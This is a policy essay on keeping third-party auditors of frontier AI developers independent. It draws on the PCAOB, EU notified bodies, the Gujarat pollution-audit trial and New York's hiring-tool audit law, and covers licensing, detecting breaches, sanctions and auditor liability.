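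Under the November summary, more protective state laws would survive, a change that addresses these critics' objection. As introduced, the bill would have overridden the Illinois audit requirement, which Trahan's office names as a target. It would probably have left California's register alone, because the bill overrides only duties on developers and the register regulates auditors.

### The regulator of company auditors

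The closest American model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after Enron collapsed. It is a private non-profit, but the SEC appoints its five board members and approves its rules and budget. An accounting firm must register with it before auditing a company whose securities trade publicly in the United States.

The PCAOB's requirements for registration are light. A firm lists its clients, fees and accountants, describes its quality controls and agrees to cooperate with investigations. It doesn't sit an exam, partly because the states already license accountants. The PCAOB is much stricter once a firm has registered. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year, and other firms that audit public companies at least every three years. It can fine firms, bar individuals and revoke registrations, so what the law calls registration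 works much like a licence.

In April 2024 the PCAOB imposed the largest penalty in its history, a $25 million fine, on KPMG's Dutch firm. More than 500 people at the firm had shared answers to training tests over about five years, and the firm had given the PCAOB's investigators false information about the sharing. The PCAOB also fined the former head of the firm's audit practice $150,000 and barred him permanently.

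KPMG Netherlands kept its registration, which was probably sensible because revocation would have punished many honest auditors and their clients. But other large firms could reasonably conclude that even widespread cheating, followed by false statements to the regulator, would lose them money and end a few careers but not put them out of business. The PCAOB has revoked the registrations of many small firms, but never that of a Big Four firm's American arm.

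### Breast implants and the EU's notified bodies

In the European Union, the maker of a risky medical device must have a "notified body" check it before sale. Most notified bodies are private organisations. A national authority designates them, which amounts to a licence, and the manufacturer chooses one and pays its fee. The EU's AI Act uses notified bodies for some high-risk AI systems, but not for general-purpose models.

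The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used this system to sell breast implants. The German group TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality controls from the late 1990s. PIP was secretly filling most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone and falsify the records.

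French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had the implants. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013.

The women also sued TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. French courts disagreed with one another for years, until a Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. One argument against TÜV Rheinland was that PIP's purchase records would have shown it was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it made.

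The PIP case is evidence that a licence doesn't make an auditor thorough, but it doesn't prove that TÜV Rheinland was corrupt, because PIP had deceived it. In 2012, two years after the PIP fraud came to light, reporters from the *British Medical Journal* and the *Daily Telegraph* found worse conduct when they posed as the makers of a hip implant with dangerous flaws and looked for a notified body that would approve it. One in Slovakia told them it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients.

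The EU then tightened the rules. Since 2021 notified bodies have had to pass a new designation process, in which experts from the Commission and other countries join the national authority. Notified bodies must also make unannounced visits to manufacturers. But designations came slowly, and soon there were too few notified bodies to do the work. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028. The strict entry test probably improved the auditors, but it also left older certificates in use for longer.

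### Who would revoke the last licence?

A regulator can easily revoke an auditor's licence when its clients can find another auditor. In May 2024 the SEC shut down the public-company practice of BF Borgers, a Colorado accounting firm. The SEC found that the firm had ignored auditing standards in work used in more than 1,500 filings and had faked documents to cover it up. Hundreds of companies suddenly needed a new auditor, but most were small and many firms could take them on.

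A large auditor is harder to replace. In 2006 Japan's financial regulator suspended most of the audit work of ChuoAoyama, one of the country's four largest firms, after some of its accountants had helped a client falsify its accounts. The suspension lasted only two months, over the summer, when most Japanese companies had finished their yearly audits. Clients left anyway, and the firm closed the following year.

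AI auditing would start out with only a few firms, like the top of the accounting market. Suppose the Under Secretary had licensed three IVOs, and one that assessed two developers turned out to have taken secret payments. If the other two IVOs were fully booked, revoking its license would leave both developers without an IVO. The bill gives them no grace period, so in theory each could owe $1 million a day for a breach it might not have caused. To avoid that outcome, an official could easily persuade herself that a warning was enough.

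Sanctions milder than revocation would help. The regulator could bar the people responsible, stop the IVO from taking new clients or put an outside monitor in its office. It could also plan for revocation by requiring each developer to name a reserve IVO. EU law lets some medical device certificates stay valid for nine months after a notified body loses its designation, provided another body takes responsibility for them.

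The FRONTIER Act makes auditors easier to replace by letting an IVO subcontract specialised work, as long as it remains responsible for the result. For example, an accounting firm could hold the licence and hire METR to test the models. If the firm lost its licence, METR's staff could do the same work for another IVO.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, would also report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry. These reports would warn Congress when a shortage of auditors was making revocation unrealistic, but they would not create any new auditors.

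### Would IVOs compete to be lenient?

Fathom's case for licensing depends on competition between IVOs, but developers would choose which one to hire. Some might prefer the most skilful, but others would prefer one that finished quickly and seldom recommended a delay, and every IVO would know this. The fake hip implant case suggests that at least some licensed auditors will sell leniency when clients can shop around.

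Fathom replies that an IVO would lose its licence if its work proved unsound. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO could earn fees for years before a bad assessment had visible consequences. The threat of losing a licence would deter leniency more effectively if the Under Secretary regularly ordered second assessments. The bill lets the Under Secretary revoke a licence when a verified model turns out to have inadequate safeguards, even if no one has been hurt.

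The regulations must also set minimum requirements for assessments, which even a cheap IVO would have to meet. These may not be enough alone, because an assessor can run every required test and still interpret the results generously. If the Under Secretary assigned IVOs to developers, an IVO couldn't win more business by being lenient. The bill doesn't provide for this, and developers might fairly object to sharing their secrets with a firm they distrust.

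### A captured or underfunded regulator

Licensing concentrates power in one office, which may come to sympathise with the industry it regulates. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG's American firm obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The firm had hired former PCAOB staff, and one of its sources was a PCAOB employee who wanted a job at KPMG. KPMG auditors reworked some of their files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million for this and for the exam cheating.

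An AI licensing office would be at least as exposed to industry influence, because it would recruit from the same few hundred specialists as the developers and IVOs, which can pay more. A cooling-off period for its own staff would reduce this risk but make recruitment harder.

Politicians can also weaken a regulator without repealing any of its powers. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the plan after its parliamentarian advised that the plan broke the rules for budget bills. That July the PCAOB's chair resigned at the request of the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins. The SEC then approved a 2026 budget for the PCAOB of about $362 million, roughly 9% less than the year before, and replaced most of its board. The SEC also removed a PCAOB chair in 2021, under Democrats.

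The PCAOB has survived partly because the law requires companies and brokers to pay a fee that covers most of its budget. Audit firms can't withhold the money, as they did from the Public Oversight Board, and Congress doesn't have to vote for it every year. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent. It lets the Under Secretary charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of the developers' own register, so licensing would depend on funding from Congress.

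The Under Secretary would also have less protection from political pressure than the PCAOB's board has. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint one person to the post, and the bill sets no fixed term. A Secretary who wanted to help a developer could replace an Under Secretary who was about to revoke the licence of that developer's IVO. State attorneys general who opted in would still receive the IVO's reports and could sue the developer, but they could not revoke the IVO's licence.

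## How would a breach of independence be found?

Most breaches would stay hidden unless someone outside the audit checked for them, because the auditor and the developer both gain from keeping quiet. The best evidence on catching dishonest auditors comes from a randomised trial in India. Outside checkers repeated a fifth of the auditors' pollution readings, and the polluting plants no longer chose or paid their auditors. False reports fell by about 80%. A similar system for frontier AI would be harder to run. Disclosure rules, record-keeping and whistleblowers are cheaper, but they mostly help a regulator decide where to look.

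### Disclosure of interests and fees

The simplest method is to make auditors list their ties to the AI industry. A regulator would need to know about every recent payment from a developer, the share of the auditor's income that comes from each client, the audit team's shareholdings and any talks about jobs with developers. It should also ask about non-cash benefits, such as free computing power or early access to a new model.

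An auditor who has taken a secret payment will leave it off the list. To catch the omission, the regulator could make developers file their own lists of what they gave to auditors, and compare these with the auditors' lists. The US government already collects information from drug and device companies about their payments to doctors.

Developers could make these lists much less useful by redacting details as trade secrets. A developer might redact the price of an audit or the terms on which an evaluator gets early access to its models. Neither would help a rival build a better model, so there is little reason to hide them from a regulator, even if the public sees only a summary.

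### Working papers

Working papers are the notes, test results and correspondence behind an audit report. For an AI audit, they should record which version of the model the auditor tested, what the auditor asked it to do, which software tools the model could use, how long the testing took and what the developer refused to provide.

Old drafts may be the most revealing part of the file. Suppose an auditor writes in a March draft that a filter misses one dangerous request in five, then calls the filter adequate in the final report in April. The developer may have fixed the filter, but then the file should contain a second test. If it contains only an email from the developer about next year's contract, the investigator has grounds to allege a breach of independence.

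Auditors can also alter an audit file after the audit, as KPMG's staff did before the British inspections of its Carillion and Regenersis audits. American rules for auditors of public companies set a date after which nobody may delete anything from the file, and any addition must state who made it, when and why. Auditors of AI developers could easily follow the same rule.

On-premises review is a bigger obstacle, because if a developer restricts note-taking and copying, as Illinois allows, there may be no file to inspect. One compromise would be to keep the full file on the developer's premises and give the regulator a cryptographic hash of each document. A hash is a short code calculated from a document's contents, and it changes if anyone edits the document. The regulator could later confirm that nobody had altered the file, without having held any secrets. The developer could still delete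 a document, but the regulator would know that one was missing.

### Do inspections make auditors better?

Inspectors can read files that the public never sees. The PCAOB is the most studied example, and the research suggests that its inspections improve audits.

Some foreign governments have refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, even auditors whose clients sell shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with auditors whom it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business, and they more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

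In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that when inspectors identified more deficiencies in a firm's audits of clients' financial controls, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions on those controls. The extra adverse opinions included ones on clients whose accounts did contain errors, so the auditors weren't just being harsher with everyone. Audit fees also rose, probably because the auditors were doing more work.

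But audit quality is difficult to measure. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia compared several common measures with the PCAOB's findings on individual audits. Audits that warned the client might fail tended to have more deficiencies, which suggests that some auditors issue these warnings to protect themselves. One of Lamoreaux's three results may therefore partly reflect caution rather than quality.

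Inspection results also depend on how hard the inspectors look. The number of deficiencies that the PCAOB found at the four largest audit firms recently fell sharply. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of a drop like this happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. The firms may have improved, or the inspectors may have become more lenient, and the PCAOB has said little about which.

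These studies are about audit quality in general, and a firm can do competent work while breaking the independence rules. ASIC's review of Australian auditors showed that inspectors who check independence specifically can find a lot. An inspector of AI auditors could run the same checks on shareholdings, fees and staff histories without knowing much about machine learning. Judging whether an evaluator had tested a model properly would take technical experts, the unredacted report and probably a visit to the developer.

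### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly outside audit. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee, as frontier developers do. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) is a study, conducted with the state's pollution regulator, of whether these auditors told the truth.

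Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. This happened even though the rules already looked strict. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification, and none could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

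The sample was all 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have these audits. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money, not from the plant.
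- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and drains.

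Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The auditors seem to have preferred numbers just below the limit, which wouldn't attract attention. The table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant.

| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

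The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement came from the arrangement and not from hiring more honest auditors. Some cheating continued, since auditors under the new system still reported far more readings just below the limit than the back-checks found.

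The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the trial, reports the drop as 28%. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, such as having their electricity cut off, because the regulator reserved these for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few very dirty plants under the old system also account for part of the average drop. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the drop was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

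### Which part of the new system worked?

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four parts contributed, because they had too few plants to test the parts separately. They argue that the parts depended on each other. If nobody checked the readings, auditors could keep the higher fee and go on making numbers up. Even an auditor facing back-checks would want to be known as lenient if plants still chose their auditors.

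There is some tentative evidence about individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors under the old system reported more accurately after a recent back-check at one of their plants. The researchers treat both findings as weaker evidence than the main results because neither comes from a randomised comparison.

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015, and software now picks the auditors so that officials can't. But 3ie, which funded the research, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the regulator still hadn't introduced on-site back-checks four years later. 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain the delay. Without these checks, the statewide version may not work as well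 as the one in the trial.

### Could anyone back-check an AI audit?

A regulator could repeat part of an AI audit in two ways. It could rerun the auditor's tests on the same version of the model, with the same tools, to see whether the results match. Or it could ask a new team to try to draw out the same dangerous capability by any method it likes.

Rerunning the auditor's tests is a better way to catch lies than having a new team run its own. A model may answer the same question differently each time, but a checker can ask it many times and compare the averages. If the auditor reported that a model completed 2% of cyberattack tasks and the checker gets 30%, the auditor needs to explain such a large difference. If a new team finds something the auditor missed, the team may just be more skilful, so its result is weaker evidence of dishonesty.

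Either way, the developer would have to keep a copy of the model that the auditor tested, including its safeguards and settings. Gujarat's checkers could come back ten days later and measure the same chimney, but an AI developer may have changed the model several times by then, or even during the original audit. If the developer controls the copy, the checker also needs a way to confirm that it matches what the auditor tested.

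Compliance audits would be harder to repeat than model tests, because a second team could read the same decision logs but would have to interview staff who had already practised their answers.

Even with few developers, back-checks could deter dishonest auditors if the regulator repeated some of the tests in every audit. Each report may rest on hundreds of separate tests, and the regulator could repeat a fifth of them. If it instead back-checked a fifth of the reports, and six developers each had one audit a year, it would check only about one report a year, and a dishonest auditor might take that risk. Repeating a fifth of the tests would add $60,000 to $120,000 to a limited engagement if costs rose in proportion, based on Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate of what one costs.

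Independent checkers would be hard to find in a field as small as AI auditing. The colleges that checked audits in Gujarat already audited a different class of plant, so they had the skills but weren't competing for the same clients. The closest equivalents in AI are probably government testing bodies, such as CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might start to collude with auditors if the checks ran for longer than their two-year trial. In AI, back-checkers and auditors may be former colleagues before the checks even begin.

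Random assignment would need changes too. An auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. They also think an auditor's reputation may matter more in a market with few firms, though they note that recent American history shows reputation isn't enough without oversight.

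### Inspectors who compete for customers

Assigning auditors would also prevent them from competing for clients by being lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied this kind of competition among garages that test vehicle emissions in New York State. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year.

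The researchers analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other test stations from 2007 to 2010. The pass rate was 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points higher for each extra competitor within 0.2 miles, depending on what else the researchers controlled for. Only about 7% of cars failed, so each extra competitor meant that roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead.

Nobody assigned competitors to garages at random, so garages in crowded areas might differ in other ways. But test stations that served only their own fleets, such as those of police departments and utilities, didn't become more lenient when they had more neighbours. They had no customers to lose, so competition is the most likely explanation for the other garages' leniency. New garages were especially lenient when they faced competition.

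This happened even though the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010. Those audits, together with complaints from drivers, led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109.

Competition would probably make AI auditors more lenient too, but not to the same degree. A garage that fails one car loses a small part of its income, whereas an IVO that recommends delaying a model could lose one of only a few possible clients. It would also risk a reputation that matters more than a garage's. The effect doesn't require many competitors, because leniency in New York kept rising up to the sixth competitor and the first few increased it most.

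Regulators can sometimes find lenient inspectors from their results alone. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found a sudden drop in the number of emissions readings at the legal limit, much like the pattern in the false readings from Gujarat. When the state tightened its limits, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. An AI regulator could similarly look for auditors whose results always fall just below the level at which a developer must add safeguards. The regulator would need many more results than a handful of yearly reports contain, which is another reason to collect individual test scores. It would also have to rule out that the developer had trained the model to stay just below that level.

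### An AI audit law with little checking

The record of New York City's AI audit law shows how little an audit requirement can achieve when nobody checks. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited every year for race and gender bias, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine an employer $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

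For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it gives employers a lot of discretion to decide whether their tools are covered. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

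The department also had trouble identifying violations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 review. The Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular difficulty when employers didn't disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

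The Comptroller also criticised how the department handled complaints and how little it investigated on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department's reviews of the bias audits were inadequate. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations. California's AB 1405 will also rely on complaints, so its agency could have the same problem.

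Frontier developers would find it harder than New York's employers to avoid an audit unnoticed. The Illinois thresholds make it harder to dispute which developers are covered, and there are so few large developers that people would notice a missing report. But if an auditor had a secret interest in the developer, its report would look just like an honest one. New York's experience is almost no help in finding such an auditor, because the city and the Comptroller were mainly checking employers.

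### Whistleblowers inside the audit firm

A junior auditor may know why a finding was removed from a report, while an inspector would struggle to work that out from the file. In 2017, a KPMG partner reported that the firm's American staff were using leaked lists of the PCAOB's planned inspections, which is how the firm's lawyers found out. But colleagues often keep quiet, as many did at EY.

Speaking up would be even harder in AI auditing. At an evaluator with 15 staff, the managers could probably guess who had complained. The whistleblower might want to work for the developer one day, and so might most of her friends. Illinois and California both provide some form of protection from dismissal, but that doesn't help her much if she can't find her next job. A reward might help more. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties of more than $1 million,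 but the penalties in current AI audit laws are mostly too small to fund rewards on that scale.

A regulator would need a secure way for an auditor to send it documents, and the law should override any confidentiality agreement that forbids this. An auditor who had worked only on the developer's premises might have nothing to send. She could still tell the regulator which document to ask for and roughly when someone changed it, which might be enough for an inspector with access to the original.

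### Comparing reports with later incidents

An incident sometimes shows that an earlier audit was wrong. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers six months after an auditor found its cyber safeguards adequate, investigators should ask whether the weakness existed during the audit, whether the auditor tested for it and what the auditor wrote down. They would need the auditor's working papers, the developer's logs and a copy of the model as it was when audited. Without these, they would have trouble checking a claim by the developer that it changed the model later, or by the auditor that the developer withheld information.

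Accounting researchers do something similar with restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, Zhang and Gunny studied audit firms that the PCAOB inspects every three years. Clients were more likely to restate their accounts if their audit firm's inspection report found serious deficiencies. The results conflicted for the larger firms that the PCAOB inspects every year. So later errors don't always show which auditors are worse, even when there are many audits to compare.

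An AI regulator would have far fewer cases, and in some of them an honest auditor will have missed something that nobody knew how to test for. A missed incident is therefore a good reason to inspect the auditor's files and payments, but it isn't enough to show bias.

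## Which sanctions are available, and how large must they be?

Fines for auditors have to be several times what the auditor gained from a breach, because most breaches go undiscovered. Few AI evaluators could pay that much, and neither Illinois's nor California's new audit law sets a fine for auditors. Enforcers would have to rely more on barring individuals from auditing, the auditor's fear of losing other clients, and penalties for developers that pressure auditors.

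### Sanctions on the audit firm

The mildest sanction is censure, a published statement that the firm broke the rules. It does the firm little harm unless its clients or donors care, and a developer that wants an easy audit may not care.

A regulator can also fine the firm or make it repay its fees from the compromised audit. Repayment alone is a weak deterrent, because if the regulator catches one breach in ten and takes back only the fee, a dishonest auditor still profits on average. The repaid fees shouldn't go to a developer that asked for the favourable report.

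A regulator can require an audit firm to pay for an outside monitor, who checks the firm's conflicts of interest for a year or two. This suits a field with few auditors because the firm can keep working. Suspension temporarily stops a firm from auditing, or only from taking new clients, while revocation ends its right to audit. Regulators often combine sanctions. When the SEC shut down the accounting firm BF Borgers in 2024, it also fined the firm $12 million.

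### Sanctions on individuals

A fine on the audit firm may not affect the person who softened the report. A regulator can fine her personally, but should forbid her employer and the developer from reimbursing her. It can also bar her from leading audits or from working for any auditor, but imprisoning her requires a criminal conviction. The SEC fined the owner of the audit firm BF Borgers $2 million and permanently suspended him from practising before it.

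A bar works even against someone with no savings, but a barred AI auditor could go to work for a developer. Under American law, an accountant whom the PCAOB has barred from audit firms can't take an accounting or financial management job at a public company without permission, and a company that knowingly hires her without it breaks the law too. A similar rule could keep a barred AI auditor out of safety jobs at frontier developers.

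### Sanctions on the developer

A developer that pressures or misleads its auditor should face penalties of its own. The FRONTIER Act would fine a very large developer that refuses an IVO access or lies in the report it must send the government after each assessment. But the Act's list of violations doesn't expressly include lying to the IVO during the assessment. The list also omits breaches of the duty to keep the assessment report and supporting material for five years, so a developer that destroyed them would face no civil penalty under that part of the bill, though it might be guilty of obstruction.

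No current AI audit law specifically penalises a developer for cutting off an evaluator's access to its next model after a critical report. A fine might not help the evaluator much. An order to restore access would be more useful, and a statute could require the developer to show a good reason for ending access within, say, a year of the report.

A regulator could also void a compromised audit and make the developer get another. After the SEC shut down the audit firm BF Borgers, SEC staff told the firm's clients that a new auditor would have to re-audit their accounts from earlier years before they could use those accounts in new filings. A developer would presumably have to pay for any repeat assessment ordered under the FRONTIER Act, but the bill has no procedure for voiding the first one.

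A frontier developer could easily afford a second audit. The delay would hurt more than the expense if the developer couldn't release a new model without a valid audit, but neither the Illinois Act nor the FRONTIER Act imposes that condition. Even so, the prospect of repeating an audit gives developers a reason to check their auditors for conflicts of interest. If the auditor deceived the developer, the developer should be able to recover the cost of the second audit from the auditor.

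The developer could also lose any legal benefit from the audit. The presumption of reasonable care in one draft of SB 813 depended on whether the model had a certificate when the victim was injured. A developer might therefore have kept its protection even if investigators later discovered that the certifier had taken bribes. A better rule would cancel the benefit retroactively, at least for a developer that knew about the conflict of interest.

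### How large must a fine be?

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people weigh the gain from an offence against the punishment and the chance of getting it. On that reasoning, a sanction deters an auditor from yielding to a client if:

p(F + L) > G

Here p is the chance of detection, F is the fine, L is the value of the other business the auditor would lose, and G is what it gains by yielding. The left side is the auditor's expected loss.

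Suppose a client pays an audit firm $4 million a year, of which 25% is profit, and will stay for five years if the firm goes easy on it. The firm gains $1 million a year, so G is $5 million. The firm has four other clients, each also worth $5 million in profit, and would lose all of them if the breach became known, so L is $20 million.

| Chance of detection (p) | F + L must exceed | Fine needed if L is zero | Fine needed if L is $20 million |
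|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 million | Over $50 million | Over $30 million |
| 25% | $20 million | Over $20 million | Any fine |
| 50% | $10 million | Over $10 million | None |

The prospect of losing its other clients is enough to deter the firm if the chance of detection is 50%, when the expected loss is $10 million, but not if the chance is 10%, when the expected loss is only $2 million.

The chance of detection in this calculation covers the whole five years. If inspectors had an independent 10% chance of catching the firm each year, they would have about a 41% chance of catching it within five years, and F + L would need to exceed only about $12 million. Yearly checks can therefore deter a breach even if each check would usually miss it.

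The example also assumes that the firm would certainly lose its client if it reported honestly. If the chance of losing the client were only 50%, G would fall to $2.5 million and every figure in the second column would halve. A legal limit on switching auditors after a bad report would also reduce the necessary fine, by making the client less likely to leave.

Better detection can replace very large fines. Raising the probability of detection, p, from 10% to 50% has the same effect on the expected penalty as multiplying the total penalty by five. At Brundage and colleagues' prices, repeating a fifth of the tests in five yearly audits might cost $300,000 to $600,000. Nobody knows whether that would raise detection to 50%, but the repeat tests would cost little compared with the sums at stake.

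### Current penalties are too small

The largest civil penalty in the Illinois Act is $3 million, and it falls on the developer. Even if it applied to the audit firm in the example, it wouldn't deter a firm with no other business to lose. The firm would gain $5 million, so it would profit even if regulators caught it every time. The $10 million maximum in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have deterred such a firm only if the chance of detection exceeded 50%.

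California's Attorney General might sue a dishonest auditor under the state's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A court would have to count at least 2,000 violations to impose a $5 million penalty. Removal from the register under AB 1405 could cost the firm far more, but only if its other clients needed a registered auditor.

Fines on developers look small because developers' revenue is so large. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $27 million a day, so the maximum Illinois penalty is less than three hours' revenue. If a lenient audit lets the developer release a model a month earlier, the penalty is a minor cost.

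Daily penalties can grow larger. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could owe $50 million if it spent 50 days using a compliance auditor that had a financial interest in it. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million for a developer with a turnover of $10 billion.

Regulators rarely fine small audit firms amounts close to those in the example. King & King was fined about £52,000, although it had earned more than £1 million a year from the client group it depended on. The calculation suggests that the ban on its auditing listed companies and the sanctions on its partner mattered more than the fine.

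### Auditors who cannot pay

An auditor can't pay more than it has. For a non-profit with $6 million in the bank, a $50 million fine is hardly worse than a $6 million one, because either would close it. If the chance of detection is 10%, its expected financial loss is at most $600,000, however large the fine.

A regulator could require auditors to carry insurance, but insurers generally won't cover deliberate wrongdoing. The regulator could instead require a deposit that the auditor loses if it breaks the rules. Large accounting firms could afford a deposit more easily than small evaluators, so this requirement might drive out the people with the best technical skills. Holding back part of each fee would be more practical. If a regulator held $500,000 of each $4 million fee for five years, the auditor in the example would have $2.5 million at stake by the end of the contract.

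A non-profit auditor's gain from yielding to a developer is also hard to measure. The auditor has no owners to enrich, but it may want early access to the developer's next model because its research depends on such access. Nobody can reliably estimate the monetary value of that access, which makes it impossible to calculate the right fine.

An auditor with only one client has no other business to lose if it is caught favoring that client. It also gains more than the profit on the contract by giving in to the client, because refusing could put it out of business. Limiting how much income an auditor can get from one client would therefore make other sanctions work better. But losing other clients is only a threat if those clients want a strict auditor.

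A very large fine, like revocation, might force an auditor that other developers need to close, so the auditor may not believe the threat. A fine payable in instalments would be more believable.

### When the reward is a job

Fines on the firm do little to deter an employee who wants to leave it. For example, a lead auditor who earns $300,000 a year and hopes that the developer will hire her for $800,000 would gain an extra $2 million over four years in the new job. To deter her at a 10% chance of detection, the sanction would have to cost her more than $20 million, which she almost certainly doesn't have.

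Barring an auditor from future audits would also do little to deter her if she plans to leave for a job at the developer. It would be better to take that job away as a reward by fining the developer if it hires her within a year of the audit. The hire would be hard to hide. This ban would burden honest auditors less if it were shorter than the one California dropped from AB 1405 and covered only the people who sign reports.

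### Suing the auditor

Anyone who relied on a false report, such as an insurer that charged the developer too little or an investor who paid too much for its shares, might sue the auditor for damages. Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under California's 2025 frontier AI law, but Wilson Sonsini notes that the law, unlike those of Illinois and New York, doesn't expressly bar private suits. People could still bring ordinary claims for fraud or negligence.

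American courts have long worried about making auditors liable to everyone who reads a report. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a lender who had no contract with a company's accountants could not sue them for negligence, but could sue them for fraud. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), only clients can sue for negligence, while people whom the auditor meant to influence can sue over careless misstatements, and a wider group can sue for fraud.

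These limits matter less for an auditor who lied about a conflict of interest than for one who was careless. But someone suing for fraud must show that they relied on the report and that the lie caused their loss. A person hurt in an attack that a model helped to plan has probably never read the audit. She might argue that the auditor had undertaken to protect the public, as women with PIP breast implants argued against TÜV Rheinland in France, but American courts might well reject the comparison.

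A lawsuit could at least reveal the auditor's files. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years, which would help someone injured long after the audit. But small evaluators couldn't pay large damages, so victims would probably sue the developer first.

### Immunity from lawsuits

IVOs lose their immunity under the FRONTIER Act if their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury, but this exception is very narrow. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The IVO must have intended to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. An IVO that took a bribe but sincerely thought the model was safe might not meet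 that definition.

Victims would also struggle to get evidence. They couldn't demand documents until the IVO had a reasonable chance to ask the court to dismiss the case, or until the court had ruled on that request. Yet evidence of a secret payment would most likely be in the IVO's own files.

The immunity covers only losses from a catastrophic risk that materialises, so an investor misled by a report could still sue if no catastrophe occurred. It also doesn't protect the unlicensed auditors who would check compliance with developers' frameworks. But an IVO needs a licence only at the time of the assessment, so it would keep its immunity for past assessments even if it later lost its licence for dishonesty.

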